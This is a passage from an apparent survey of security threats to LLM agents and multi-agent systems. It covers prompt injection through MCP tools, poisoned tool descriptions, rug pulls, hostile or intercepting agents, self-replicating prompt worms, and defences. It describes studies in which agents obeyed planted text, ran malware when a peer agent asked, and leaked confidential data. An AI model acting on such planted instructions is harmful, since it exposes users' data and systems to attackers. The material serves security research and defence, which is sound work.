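4. It reads a confidential wiki page that the contributor has no right to open.
5. It posts the contents of that page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor can read them.

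The attacker in this case controls a source, and the tool only carries the text, but the tool's design still affected the outcome. Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around outside content so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs but not to pull request descriptions. Even with the markers, a model may follow the planted text.

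The attack worked on two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker must be able to write a pull request in some project, and someone with access the attacker lacks must give its text to an agent. Manifold considers this difference in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than contributors. The agent must also have permission to run tools without asking each time. Approval prompts would have given the reviewer a chance to notice an unexpected job in another project, but Manifold tested with them switched off. Automated reviews also remove that chance, since they start without a person asking for them.

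Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to limit access to projects and review changes before giving them to an AI tool. Reviewing changes is of little use against text that the reviewer can't see. On July 21 The Hacker News found the gap still present in the current source code, with no fixed release and no entry in public vulnerability databases. On August 5 Microsoft (2026) recommended that customers use its hosted version of the server whenever possible. This may not fix the problem, because Manifold attributed the fault to the server's code and not to how the agent connects to it, although it had tested only the local version.

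No public report showed anyone using the Azure attack outside Manifold's tests, but hidden comments have appeared elsewhere. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described someone planting instructions in hidden comments on GitHub issues, which are public bug reports. The target was a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot answered new issues and could search and read the files and propose changes. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

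For developers who build WebMCP tools, Chrome (2026) recommends labeling any tool that returns user-generated or outside content with "untrustedContentHint", to signal that the agent should treat the content with more care. This would suit a case like the Azure server, where the developer is honest and knows that strangers wrote the text. It does not protect against a hostile tool, because the tool's developer can leave the label off. For agent developers, Chrome (2026) recommends scanning both tool descriptions and results for planted instructions. It also suggests using a critic, a separate model that checks whether a planned call matches the user's request, usually without reading the untrusted content.

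### Descriptions written to win selection

A tool has to be called before it can return a hostile result or collect information from the agent. When several tools offer the same function, the attacker needs the agent to choose the malicious one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, studied systems with too many tools for the model to read about at once. These systems choose in two steps. For a task q and a library D of tool descriptions, a retriever selects the k closest descriptions, and the language model E then picks one of them, d*:

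D_k = Top-k(q; D)

E(q, D_k) = d*

The retriever works like the one in RAG, and the attack follows PoisonedRAG's two-part design. One part of the tool's description is meant to get the tool retrieved, and the other to get the model to select it. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as questions about the weather, but doesn't know the users' exact requests, the other tools, the retriever or the model, and can't run queries against the system.

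The attacker therefore builds an imitation of the system with invented requests q₁ to q_m, a substitute library D′, a substitute retriever and a substitute model E′. The aim is to find the description d that maximises

(1/m) Σᵢ 𝕀[ E′(qᵢ, Top-k′(qᵢ; D′ ∪ {d})) = d ]

which is the share of invented requests for which the substitute model picks the malicious tool. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model writes the retrieval part by summarising what a tool would need to do to answer all the invented requests. The more complex version then swaps individual words to bring the embedding closer to those of the requests.

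The researchers tested eight language models and four retrievers. On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool always reached the final shortlist. When the attacker developed the tool's description on Llama 3.3 70B and the real system used GPT-4o, the simpler attack succeeded in 96.43% of attempts. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact rate is less informative than the fact that a description written for one model worked on another.

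The defences that the researchers tested performed badly. The attack still succeeded in 99.71% of attempts against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. This is not surprising, since the model has to compare descriptions and choose one, and a description can influence that choice without giving an order. A filter for improbable wording missed 85.71% of the descriptions from the simpler attack when the researchers set it to flag fewer than 1% of honest ones.

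These rates apply only when the malicious tool is already in the library. They measure how often the model selected the tool, not whether harm followed. The harm depends on what the tool's code does with the call. For example, code that copies each request to the attacker needs no planted instruction, so training the model to resist such instructions would not stop it. *MalTool* (2026) describes what malicious tool code does as largely unexplored, because earlier research concentrated on getting users to install malicious tools and agents to select them.

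### Tools changed after approval

A developer can inspect a tool before connecting it to an agent, but that inspection doesn't cover later changes. Shi and colleagues point out that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The attacker can offer a harmless tool, wait for people to adopt it and then add malicious instructions to its description.

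Some settings make it easier for an attacker to change a tool after it has been approved. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports findings from Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents. If a developer configures an MCP server to use the "latest" version of its software, the host downloads the current version each time the agent loads. Specifying an exact version prevents this for software that runs on the developer's own machine. A server that runs on the publisher's machines is harder to check. The host can save the approved description and compare it with each new one, but this won't reveal a change in the server's code.

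### How common malicious tools are

Ox Security, another company that sells security products, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its report covered MCP servers, agent skills (files of instructions that an agent loads into its context) and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, and code that runs during installation or loading appeared in 16%. For flagged agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

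The 22% is a share of flagged servers, not of all servers, so it does not measure how likely a developer is to encounter a suspicious one. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the total number of flagged servers. Ox's figures depend on its own criteria for flagging, and it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious.

Rug pulls may be less common than their prominence in security advice suggests. Ox Security reports that 82% of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed. That figure could still include some rug pulls, because a server may have had a harmless version before Ox first saw it. An attacker may have little reason to wait if nobody inspects the first version, and Ox reports on its website that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without reviewing it. Ox also found that 67% of servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the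 publisher, where nobody else can verify which code is running.

### Tools that waste tokens

A hostile tool can also do damage by making the agent expensive to run. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of a run as the total number of input and output tokens over all model calls, and describes three ways a tool can increase it. The tool can return a very large result, or add useless text that stays in the agent's context and that the model must reprocess at each later step. A result of 10,000 tokens that stays in the context for 20 more calls adds 200,000 input tokens. The tool can also keep reporting errors or timeouts, so that the agent repeatedly retries, changes the parameters or makes a new plan.

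Chen and colleagues cite another study that measured per-query costs of up to 658 times normal. The agent may still finish the task correctly, so the user may not notice until the bill arrives. In a multi-agent pipeline, an error report can also lead the orchestrator to call other agents, each of which uses more tokens.

Limits on token use are easier to enforce than limits on what a model treats as true, because ordinary software can count tokens. Chen and colleagues propose giving each subtask a fixed allowance that the agent can't renew by retrying, with a separate, limited reserve for recovering from genuine faults. Search Engine Journal reports that Chrome's guidance for WebMCP limits a tool's description to 500 characters and a single result to about 1,500. Those limits would stop an enormous result but not the sample poisoned descriptions in *MCPTox*, which are all well under 500 characters.

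## Controlling one agent

Models learn to treat a tool's results as outside content, but they receive another agent's message as work or a request from a peer. An agent may also help decide the outcome by voting, judging other agents' answers or reporting that a job is done.

### Four positions inside the pipeline

Yang and colleagues distinguish a member adversary, who controls a participating agent, from an infrastructure adversary, who controls a shared component such as the router that carries messages. For an attacker with a single resource, four cases are worth separating:

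| Position | What it offers that a poisoned document does not | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent malicious from the start | Hostile instructions for the whole run, and a reply fitted to every message | Someone has to admit the agent to the pipeline |
| An honest agent taken over during a run | The agent's tools, permissions and standing with its colleagues | The planted text has to win control and keep it as new instructions arrive |
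| An impostor that answers in an agent's place | Messages under a trusted name, with no need to persuade the real agent's model | It lacks the real agent's tools and history, and a check of credentials may expose it |
| An interceptor who alters messages between honest agents | A view of the conversation, and the chance to change what an agent reads at each exchange | An honest agent still has to act on the altered message |

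An attack that takes over an agent through a source or tool overlaps with the attacks described earlier, because the source or tool is the attacker's one resource and the agent is the first thing the attacker captures with it. Some planted prompts also instruct the agent to copy them into its own messages.

If an attacker controls the file reader in the five-agent pipeline, it can invent a clause when the orchestrator asks what a contract says about termination. No other agent opens files, so the orchestrator has nothing to compare the answer with. A forum post could make the same claim about the contract, but the orchestrator would see it as coming from an unknown source, not from the agent it relies on to read the file.

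Most experiments create the malicious agent by rewriting its system prompt. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, uses "impersonation" to mean a line in the user's request that falsely claims the authority of, say, an administrator. That attack succeeded in 82% of cases on average in one configuration, but the figure doesn't measure how often an impostor agent would succeed.

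### Requests from a colleague

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether a model that refuses a request from outside will carry it out for another agent. The researchers tried to get 18 models, the newest from mid-2025, to run malware on the machine where the agent worked. They used three routes:

| Route of the request | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user's own message | 17 of 18 |
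| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

The third route used a pipeline of two agents. The first had no terminal access and answered the user's questions from a document store that held the poisoned document. The second had a terminal and ran whatever the first asked it to. The first agent passed on the bare command from the document, and the second ran it. The user still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong.

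Three models treated peers differently from outsiders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted the poisoned document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct request, but all three ran the malware when a peer agent asked. The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents.

The 100% means that every model obeyed a peer at least once, not that it always would. The researchers tried six prompts, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. A model that obeyed in only one run out of ten would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent runs (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

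The routes also differed in more than the sender. The command reached the second agent without the persuasive text that had surrounded it, and that text may have alerted the models that refused. The second agent's role was also to carry out the first agent's instructions. A cleaner test would send identical words to the same agent and change only the sender's name. It may matter little to developers which difference caused the result, since real pipelines also drop context and include agents whose job is to carry out instructions.

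These rates apply to the models tested, which are now old. A related weakness was still present in 2026, when He, Chen and colleagues found delegated text labelled as a user's message.

A hostile agent may also get what it wants by asking politely. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, paired an agent that holds sensitive data with one that needs part of it for a legitimate task. For instance, a project manager's agent needs the team's total payroll, and the other agent can give the total or the full list of names and salaries. They set the holder's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios. Their over-exposure rate for a scenario S at trust level τ is

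OER(S, τ) = (1/|G|) Σ 𝕀[ O contains something outside A* ]

where G is the set of exchanges, O is what the holder finally discloses and A* is the least the task requires. Higher trust made the tasks succeed more often and raised the over-exposure rate.

This result follows partly from the design, because the trust setting changes how readily the holder refuses or asks for verification and how much detail it adds. A trusting agent was therefore bound to disclose more. But the requesting agent was not hostile. If a cooperative holder discloses too much to an honest agent, a malicious one can obtain the extra information without planting any instruction.

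### One faulty agent in different topologies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much one bad agent lowers the quality of a group's work. It used six existing systems, two for each of three topologies: linear, where each agent hands its work to the next; flat, where agents exchange messages as equals; and hierarchical, where a higher agent receives the answers of several others.

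Two methods introduced errors. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that it keeps doing its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages, by default a fifth of the lines in every message. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and wrote code, solved trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

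| Topology | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |

The topologies ranked in the same order for both models and both methods. The size of the drop for the hierarchical topology is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which doesn't fit an average of 5.5%. With only two systems per topology, differences in prompts and roles may also explain some of the gap between topologies.

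The hierarchical systems did well when the faulty agent was a subordinate. It was one of two debaters in the first system and a solver in the second, so another agent could still reject its work. When Huang and colleagues placed the fault in a higher-ranking agent in two of the other systems, the results got worse. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the score for code was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, where one agent instructs another, the score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty instructor. A hierarchy probably protects the group from its lower members but makes it more dependent on the one at the top.

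Performance dropped most on code, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation, where a small error does less damage. Subtle errors also did more harm than obvious ones. Raising the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the performance of three systems, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes the correction also fixed an older mistake, and the group wrote better code than it would have without the corrupted messages.

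A false comment in the code could mislead all six systems. In one case, the other agents found a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same code with a false comment that the bug was fixed. A hostile agent can exploit this by describing its work dishonestly, even when the other agents can inspect it.

Rewriting an agent's role to make it hostile reduced performance by an average of 18.2% on GPT-4o, compared with 11.4% on GPT-3.5, the weaker model. GPT-4o followed the hostile instructions more faithfully, whereas GPT-3.5 agents sometimes failed to introduce errors and instead made the corrections that other agents requested.

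*TAMAS* gives a different picture of topology. Kavathekar and colleagues built systems of four agents for education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and tested ten models, from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 8B. In the attack closest to Huang and colleagues' experiment, one agent's system prompt tells it to give wrong or inconsistent answers, misuse tools or add noise. The attack had 50 cases per model. In AutoGen, a framework for building such systems, success ranged from 20 to 70% depending on the model and the configuration, but the averages for the three configurations were almost equal:

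| Configuration in AutoGen | One hostile agent | Planted instructions in outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | 44% | 27% |
| Fixed order | 47% | 56% |
| Agents hand over to each other | 47% | 52% |

The results may disagree because the studies used different criteria. Huang and colleagues scored the group's final work, which an agent higher in the hierarchy can repair. In *TAMAS*, the hostile agent could have its own malicious tools, and another agent's later judgement cannot undo a harmful tool call.

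The last column shows no simple ranking of the entry points. A hostile agent was more effective than planted text with a central orchestrator, but slightly less effective in the other two configurations. The planted text in those tests aimed at a specific harmful tool call, whereas the hostile agent was crude and made little effort to persuade anyone. In the hostile-agent cases, the agents almost never refused, and failed attacks nearly always failed because the system tried the harmful task but didn't manage it.

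### Altered messages between honest agents

An interceptor leaves every agent as its developer made it. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attacker who can read and manipulate only the messages that go to one victim. The attacker knows the task but not the topology or the models. An outside language model does the work:

1. It reads the messages meant for the victim.
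2. It compares them with its earlier instructions and judges whether those brought the goal closer.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to its colleagues, who have no reason to suspect it.

An attacker who intercepts messages can see another agent's objection and answer it in the next round, whereas an attacker who poisons a document gets no such feedback.

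He et al. tested this on GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four topologies. The attacker wanted either a refusal to answer or a particular change to the output. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. In coding tasks, the change was an extra function that scans the names of the user's files, and it ended up in the final program in at least 73% of attempts. The other agents may have accepted it because the program still did what the user wanted.

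For multiple-choice questions, the change was harder to hide. The attacker had to shift the answer by four letters, from A to E for example, which gives an answer that was never among the options. An attacker who promoted a plausible wrong option might have done better. On biology questions in AutoGen, success depended heavily on whose messages the attacker could alter:

| Topology | Victim | Success |
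|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | Second agent | 93.1% |
| Group chat of three | Second to answer | 43.9% |
| Group chat of three | Last to answer | 95.3% |
| Tree | Lower agent | 40.7% |
| Tree | Upper agent | 67.4% |

The paper's tables give conflicting figures for the same tests in Camel. In the group chat, a separate model read the whole discussion and gave the final answer. Moving the attack from the second agent to the last one more than doubled its success, perhaps because no honest agent could reply afterwards.

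The attacker's style also affected the success rate. When the victim was the second agent in the group chat, the least persuasive version of the attack succeeded 13.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the most persuasive version, which claimed expertise, offered evidence and refused to negotiate.

The attack succeeded more often against MetaGPT than against ChatDev, two existing programming systems. MetaGPT passes work down a chain without a correcting step, and the attack succeeded in at least 75% of cases whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents that play the chief executive and the chief product officer. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, which He et al. think left these two agents no way to put code into the product. The attack succeeded in 45 to 56% of cases through the chief technology officer and 60 to 69% through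 the programmer, who both take part in the coding.

### One adversary in a debate

Developers sometimes have several agents answer the same question and discuss it, hoping the agents will correct each other. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary into such a debate. Three agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and could revise their own. There were three rounds in total, and a majority vote decided the result. The adversary received a wrong answer to defend and a reminder in each round not to give it up. The questions came from four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

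An adversary damages such a group both with its own vote and by changing other agents' votes. The table shows only the second effect, because it compares the last round with the first, and the adversary's vote already counted in the first. The ranges cover the four tests.

| Model | Change in the group's accuracy, in points | Change in agreement with the adversary, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 to −20 | +28 to +40 |
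| Llama 3 8B | −25 to −12 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23 to −9 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 to −9 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

The GPT-4o agents agreed less with the adversary as the debate went on, while every other group agreed more. More discussion did not help the weaker models. In a test of up to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Adding agents raised the group's accuracy because it reduced the adversary's share of the vote, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount from round to round. Warning the agents that one participant might be hostile helped some models but not others.

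All five models are outdated, and GPT-4o's results suggest that stronger models may resist bad arguments much better. That doesn't make a group of strong models safe, because a model can be good at rejecting false arguments and still follow instructions in a message from its own workflow. The agents that He and colleagues attacked also ran on GPT-4o, but the interceptor sent its victim instructions instead of arguments.

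### What one vote can change

A worked example separates the effect of the vote from the effect of persuasion. Five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and an honest program counts the votes. If all five are honest, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 94%

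Now one agent is hostile and always votes for the wrong answer. At least three of the four honest agents have to be right:

4(0.8³)(0.2) + 0.8⁴ = 0.410 + 0.410 ≈ 82%

One hostile vote uses up almost the whole benefit of having a group, since a single honest agent would be right 80% of the time. Other ways of settling the answer do worse or depend more on luck:

| How the system settles the answer | All five honest | One always wrong |
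|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 94% | 82% |
| One reply chosen at random | 80% | 64% |
| One fixed agent decides | 80% | 80% if that agent is honest, 0% if it is hostile |

The last row describes many real pipelines. The final agent writes the answer in a chain, and the orchestrator writes it in a hub design, no matter how many workers it consults. An attacker who controls that agent can choose the answer without persuading any other agent.

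If the agents debate before they vote, the hostile one can also lower the others' accuracy. Suppose its arguments are moderately persuasive and lower each honest agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%, with their errors still independent. The majority is then right 65% of the time. The hostile vote alone lowered the majority's accuracy by 12 points, and the persuasion lowers it by another 17. If each honest agent's accuracy falls to 60%, the majority is right only 48% of the time.

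### The Byzantine condition

The example relies on an honest counter. Without one, the agents have to establish the result by messaging each other, and a hostile agent can report "yes" to one colleague and "no" to another. In distributed computing, a component that may misbehave in any way at all, including this one, is called Byzantine. (*TAMAS* borrows the word for an agent that produces wrong or nonsensical output.) The classical condition for guaranteed agreement among n members, of which at most f are Byzantine, is

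f < n/3

Three agents can't tolerate even one Byzantine agent among them. Suppose A tells B "yes" and C "no", and B truthfully tells C that A said "yes". C can't tell whether A gave two different answers or B is lying about A. A fourth agent can resolve the ambiguity. Five agents can still tolerate only one Byzantine agent, and tolerating two takes seven.

The condition assumes that the list of members is known, that there is a fixed limit on how many are faulty, and that members can tell who sent them each message directly. It applies when members can't prove to each other what a third member said. Digital signatures can relax the condition if messages also arrive within a known time.

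Multi-agent LLM systems often break these assumptions. Yang and colleagues point out that the share of malicious members can change when agents can join or start others during a run. A guarantee that limits this share therefore means little until the system defines who counts as a member. For example, one hostile agent among five may be within the limit, but if it can start two more agents that it controls, three of the seven are hostile and the limit is exceeded. An impostor also makes the membership list unreliable, because the other agents no longer know who sent a message.

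Even when every assumption holds, the protocol guarantees only that the honest agents settle on the same value, and that they keep their initial value if they all started with the same one. It does not check whether the value is true, so if every honest agent starts with the same false belief, a correct protocol will preserve that belief against any attempt by the hostile agent to change it. Five agents with one hostile member meet the condition, but in the worked example their majority is still wrong 18% of the time because honest agents also make mistakes.

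### Shared sources and shared models

The 94% also depends on independent errors, and a single poisoned source can remove that independence without a hostile agent. If all five agents read the same false page and believe it, all five vote for the wrong answer and the majority is wrong every time. If this happens for a fraction q of questions, and the agents err independently on the rest, the group's accuracy is

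(1 − q) × 94%

If a shared page deceives every agent on q = 13% of questions, accuracy falls to 82%, the same as when one agent votes wrongly on every question. The page is also harder to detect, because the deceived agents agree with each other, while a hostile agent keeps dissenting from the majority.

Yang and colleagues note that shared models and prompts, like shared evidence, can correlate agents' behaviour, so that agreement overstates the support for an answer. Huang and colleagues observe that most multi-agent systems use one model for all their agents. In the extreme case, five copies always give the same answer, so the group is right 80% of the time, the same as one agent. Real copies fall between this case and full independence, since they may have different roles and contexts.

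If the agents were perfect copies, the attacker would also do better to control a page they all read than to control one agent. One hostile vote never changes the result against four identical honest ones, but the page can mislead all four honest agents. Using different models reduces the risk that one weakness misleads all the agents, but it doesn't help if they read the same page, or separate pages that repeat the same false press release. A quorum rule, which accepts a result only when a set number of agents support it, counts supporting agents even if they all relied on the same source.

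## How planted content travels from agent to agent

When an attacker controls a forum post, only the agent that opens the thread reads it, and the other agents usually rely on that agent's account. The attacker is not one of the agents and has no vote.

### One sentence, from a forum post to stored notes

Suppose the user of the five-agent pipeline asks for a summary of a thread about a software fault. One post advises readers to email their configuration file to a support address before they try the fix, and the address belongs to the attacker. The sentence might then travel like this:

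| Step | What the agent writes | What the next reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The web researcher summarises the thread | Users recommend sending the file to support first | A single unknown person gave this advice |
| The orchestrator forwards it | A request to the mail agent to send the file | The request began on a web page |
| The orchestrator stores its notes | A step in the project's usual procedure | Which task produced the step |
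| The coder rereads the notes in a later task | A step in its own plan | Anyone outside the project had a part in it |

An agent is most likely to drop a planted sentence when it summarises the text. It keeps what is relevant to its task, so it may well leave out a command about something else. It is more likely to keep advice that looks like part of the answer. It may be especially likely to keep addresses, links and figures, because an accurate summary has to copy them exactly.

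Planted text also spreads less reliably when a model has to restate it. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that exchange messages. Hops from one agent to the next succeeded 96% of the time when the agent passed on the attacker's text by recommending a skill file, 86% when it shared a link to a web page, and 74% when its model had to restate the text. As the restated text travelled, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the requested change became vaguer.

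Rewording can also help the attacker by removing signs that something is wrong, which may have happened in the malware tests in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. A delegated message may also carry a higher-ranking label than the page its content came from.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) shows planted content travelling over three hops in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. A compromised agent sent a second agent an urgent order to drop all other work and prepare a dangerous mixture. The second agent told the laboratory's manager that it was redirecting resources. The manager then asked the robot engineer to get the equipment ready and follow the safety protocols that the first agent had confirmed. The engineer had less reason to refuse than the second agent did, because the manager's request came from the right superior, did not sound urgent and mentioned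 safety.

### The chance of success as a product

The whole journey succeeds only if every stage does. For content that makes h hops,

P = r × a × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_h × e

where r is the chance that an agent reads the content, a the chance that this agent accepts it, sᵢ the chance that it survives hop i in a usable form, and e the chance that it produces the attacker's effect on arrival. Each factor assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded.

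The first factor is whether the agent reads the planted content at all. In a test from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent obeyed an instruction planted in the calendar's result. When the researchers moved the instruction to the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar alone and never opened the list. A log would record this as a failed attack, even though the model never saw the instruction and so had no chance to resist it.

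Small differences in survival grow quickly with distance. These figures are illustrative:

| Hops | 90% survival per hop | 60% survival per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% |

If r is 50%, a is 40% and e is 50%, their product is 10%. Over five hops, the attack then succeeds about 6% of the time if survival per hop is 90%, and about 0.8% of the time if it is 60%.

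The table assumes that planted text has the same chance of surviving each hop, regardless of what happened at earlier hops. This is often wrong, because the hops share the same text and frequently the same model. Suppose every agent uses the same model, which always passes on half of an attacker's sentences and never passes on the other half. The sentences that survive the first hop survive all five, so 50% remain, whereas independent hops with the same average survival rate would leave about 3%.

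Results from Zhang and colleagues show a similar dependence between stages. On the model GLM-5, the planted text entered the victim's configuration in 64% of trials, ran in 61% and spread in 63%. If these stages were independent, all three would happen together in about 25% of trials. They did so in 56%, because a victim that accepted the text usually ran and spread it too. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. Some agents in the simulated laboratory recognised the malicious order and warned other agents, which makes several later hops harder at once.

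Content can often reach its target by more than one route. If m independent routes have chances P₁ to P_m, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_m)

If three independent routes each have an 8% chance of carrying the planted sentence through, the chance that at least one does is 22%. Routes that begin with the same agent aren't independent, however. If the web researcher leaves the sentence out of its summary, the sentence can't spread from the forum post by any route.

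Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. In *AgentWorm*, an infected agent could try up to three times, which raised success from 54% to 78% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 48% to 56% on GLM-5. Three independent attempts would have raised it to 90% and 86%. Evidently, some refusals were due to chance, but others persisted across attempts.

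### Prompts that copy themselves

An attacker can try to help planted text survive from one agent to the next by writing it as a self-copying prompt. The prompt contains instructions for each agent to do something and to include the prompt itself in its output, so that the next agent receives the original wording instead of a summary.

Three studies from 2024 established that planted content can travel from agent to agent. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues used a single adversarial image against agents that can retrieve images, and the title claims exponential spread to a million agents. Later researchers disagree about whether the attack copies itself. Lee and Tiwari say in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that it doesn't, while Peigné and colleagues list it as a demonstration of replication in an "abstract" and unrealistic environment.

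*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a self-copying attack on email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve old messages as context for drafting new ones. The assistant stores a poisoned message and retrieves it for a later request. The model then copies the malicious prompt from that message into an outgoing email, possibly with private details from the victim's other mail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the Morris II researchers tested the attack in a controlled setting with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that writes to ten others would infect two on average, if all ten use the same automation. The worm can spread without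 anyone clicking on anything, but only if the software stores, retrieves and processes the message automatically. The researchers showed that such a worm is feasible but did not observe one on public email.

Lee and Tiwari applied the attack within a single application. An agent that reads a web page, PDF or email passes its work to a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer. Normally, each agent performs a different function, and together they compute f₁ ∘ f₂ ∘ … ∘ f_N(x). Once the planted prompt has spread, every agent performs the same function, which Lee and Tiwari write as PromptInfection^(N)(x, data). The "data" is a note passed along with the prompt, to which each agent adds information.

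They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on 360 pairs of user requests and attacks, and compared self-copying prompts with prompts that only asked the first agent to pass on a command. The result depended on how much each agent could see:

- When every agent saw the complete message history, self-copying gave a 13.92% higher success rate on GPT-4o and was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5 for scams, malware links and altered content. For data theft with more than three agents, the simpler prompt did better by an average of 8.48%, perhaps because copying gave the agents one more thing to get right.
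- When agents saw only part of the history, self-copying success fell by about 20%, and the simpler prompt struggled to compromise more than two agents.

When agents see the complete history, a late agent can read the planted text directly even if an earlier agent ignored it. When they see only part of the history, a single agent that doesn't pass the text on stops it from reaching later agents.

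GPT-3.5 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, partly because it more often failed to carry out the instruction, either damaging the copy or doing nothing. When GPT-4o obeyed, it copied accurately. Both models are now old, so their rates matter little, but newer models can also copy accurately, so their protection has to come from refusing the instruction.

Some attacks do damage simply by spreading. In CORBA, which Yang and colleagues cite as direct evidence of lost availability, a blocked agent stops working and spreads the disruption to others. The attacker doesn't need to reach an agent with a valuable tool, because each blocked agent adds to the damage.

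### Spread without exact copies, and the price of suspicion

The agents in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory mostly spread new versions of the malicious order rather than exact copies, so a filter that searches for the original text would miss much of the spread.

In each simulation, the researchers gave the manager a normal research task. After two messages, they sent one of 12 malicious orders to a random agent other than the manager and the robot engineer. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code that started the dangerous reaction. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five settings. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 23.3% of runs on average and in half of those on GPT-4o mini.

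Two of the defences were safety instructions in every agent's system prompt. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already met a malicious message and handled it well. In the passive versions the agent only refuses, and in the active versions it also warns others. To check whether the defences made agents too cautious, the researchers separately measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

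| Defence | Runs without the malicious outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation, which the instructions caused and the vaccines, on average, did not. With active instructions, no attack succeeded against one version of GPT-4o, but its acceptance of unusual requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%, which limits an agent's use to its colleagues. The active vaccine was slightly more secure than the instructions, but the difference is within the margin of error. The test covered only one laboratory, simple attacks and models from 2024, and accepting unusual requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

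### How one altered result affects the others

Planted content can do harm without spreading as an instruction. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, altered results inside a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents, a router and a final gate that approves or rejects actions, all running on GPT-4o mini. They ran each query twice from the same starting state, once clean and once with the attack, and scored how far each agent's output changed. The harm amplification of an attack is

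HA = H_global / H_local

H_global adds up the changes in all participating agents, and H_local counts only the agents that the attacker targeted. Without a defence, the averages were:

| Attack | Success rate | Harm amplification | Impact, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58% | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several specialists working together | 69% | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared context | 71% | 1.64 | 0.33 |
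| Delayed or recurring attack | 60% | 1.49 | 0.49 |

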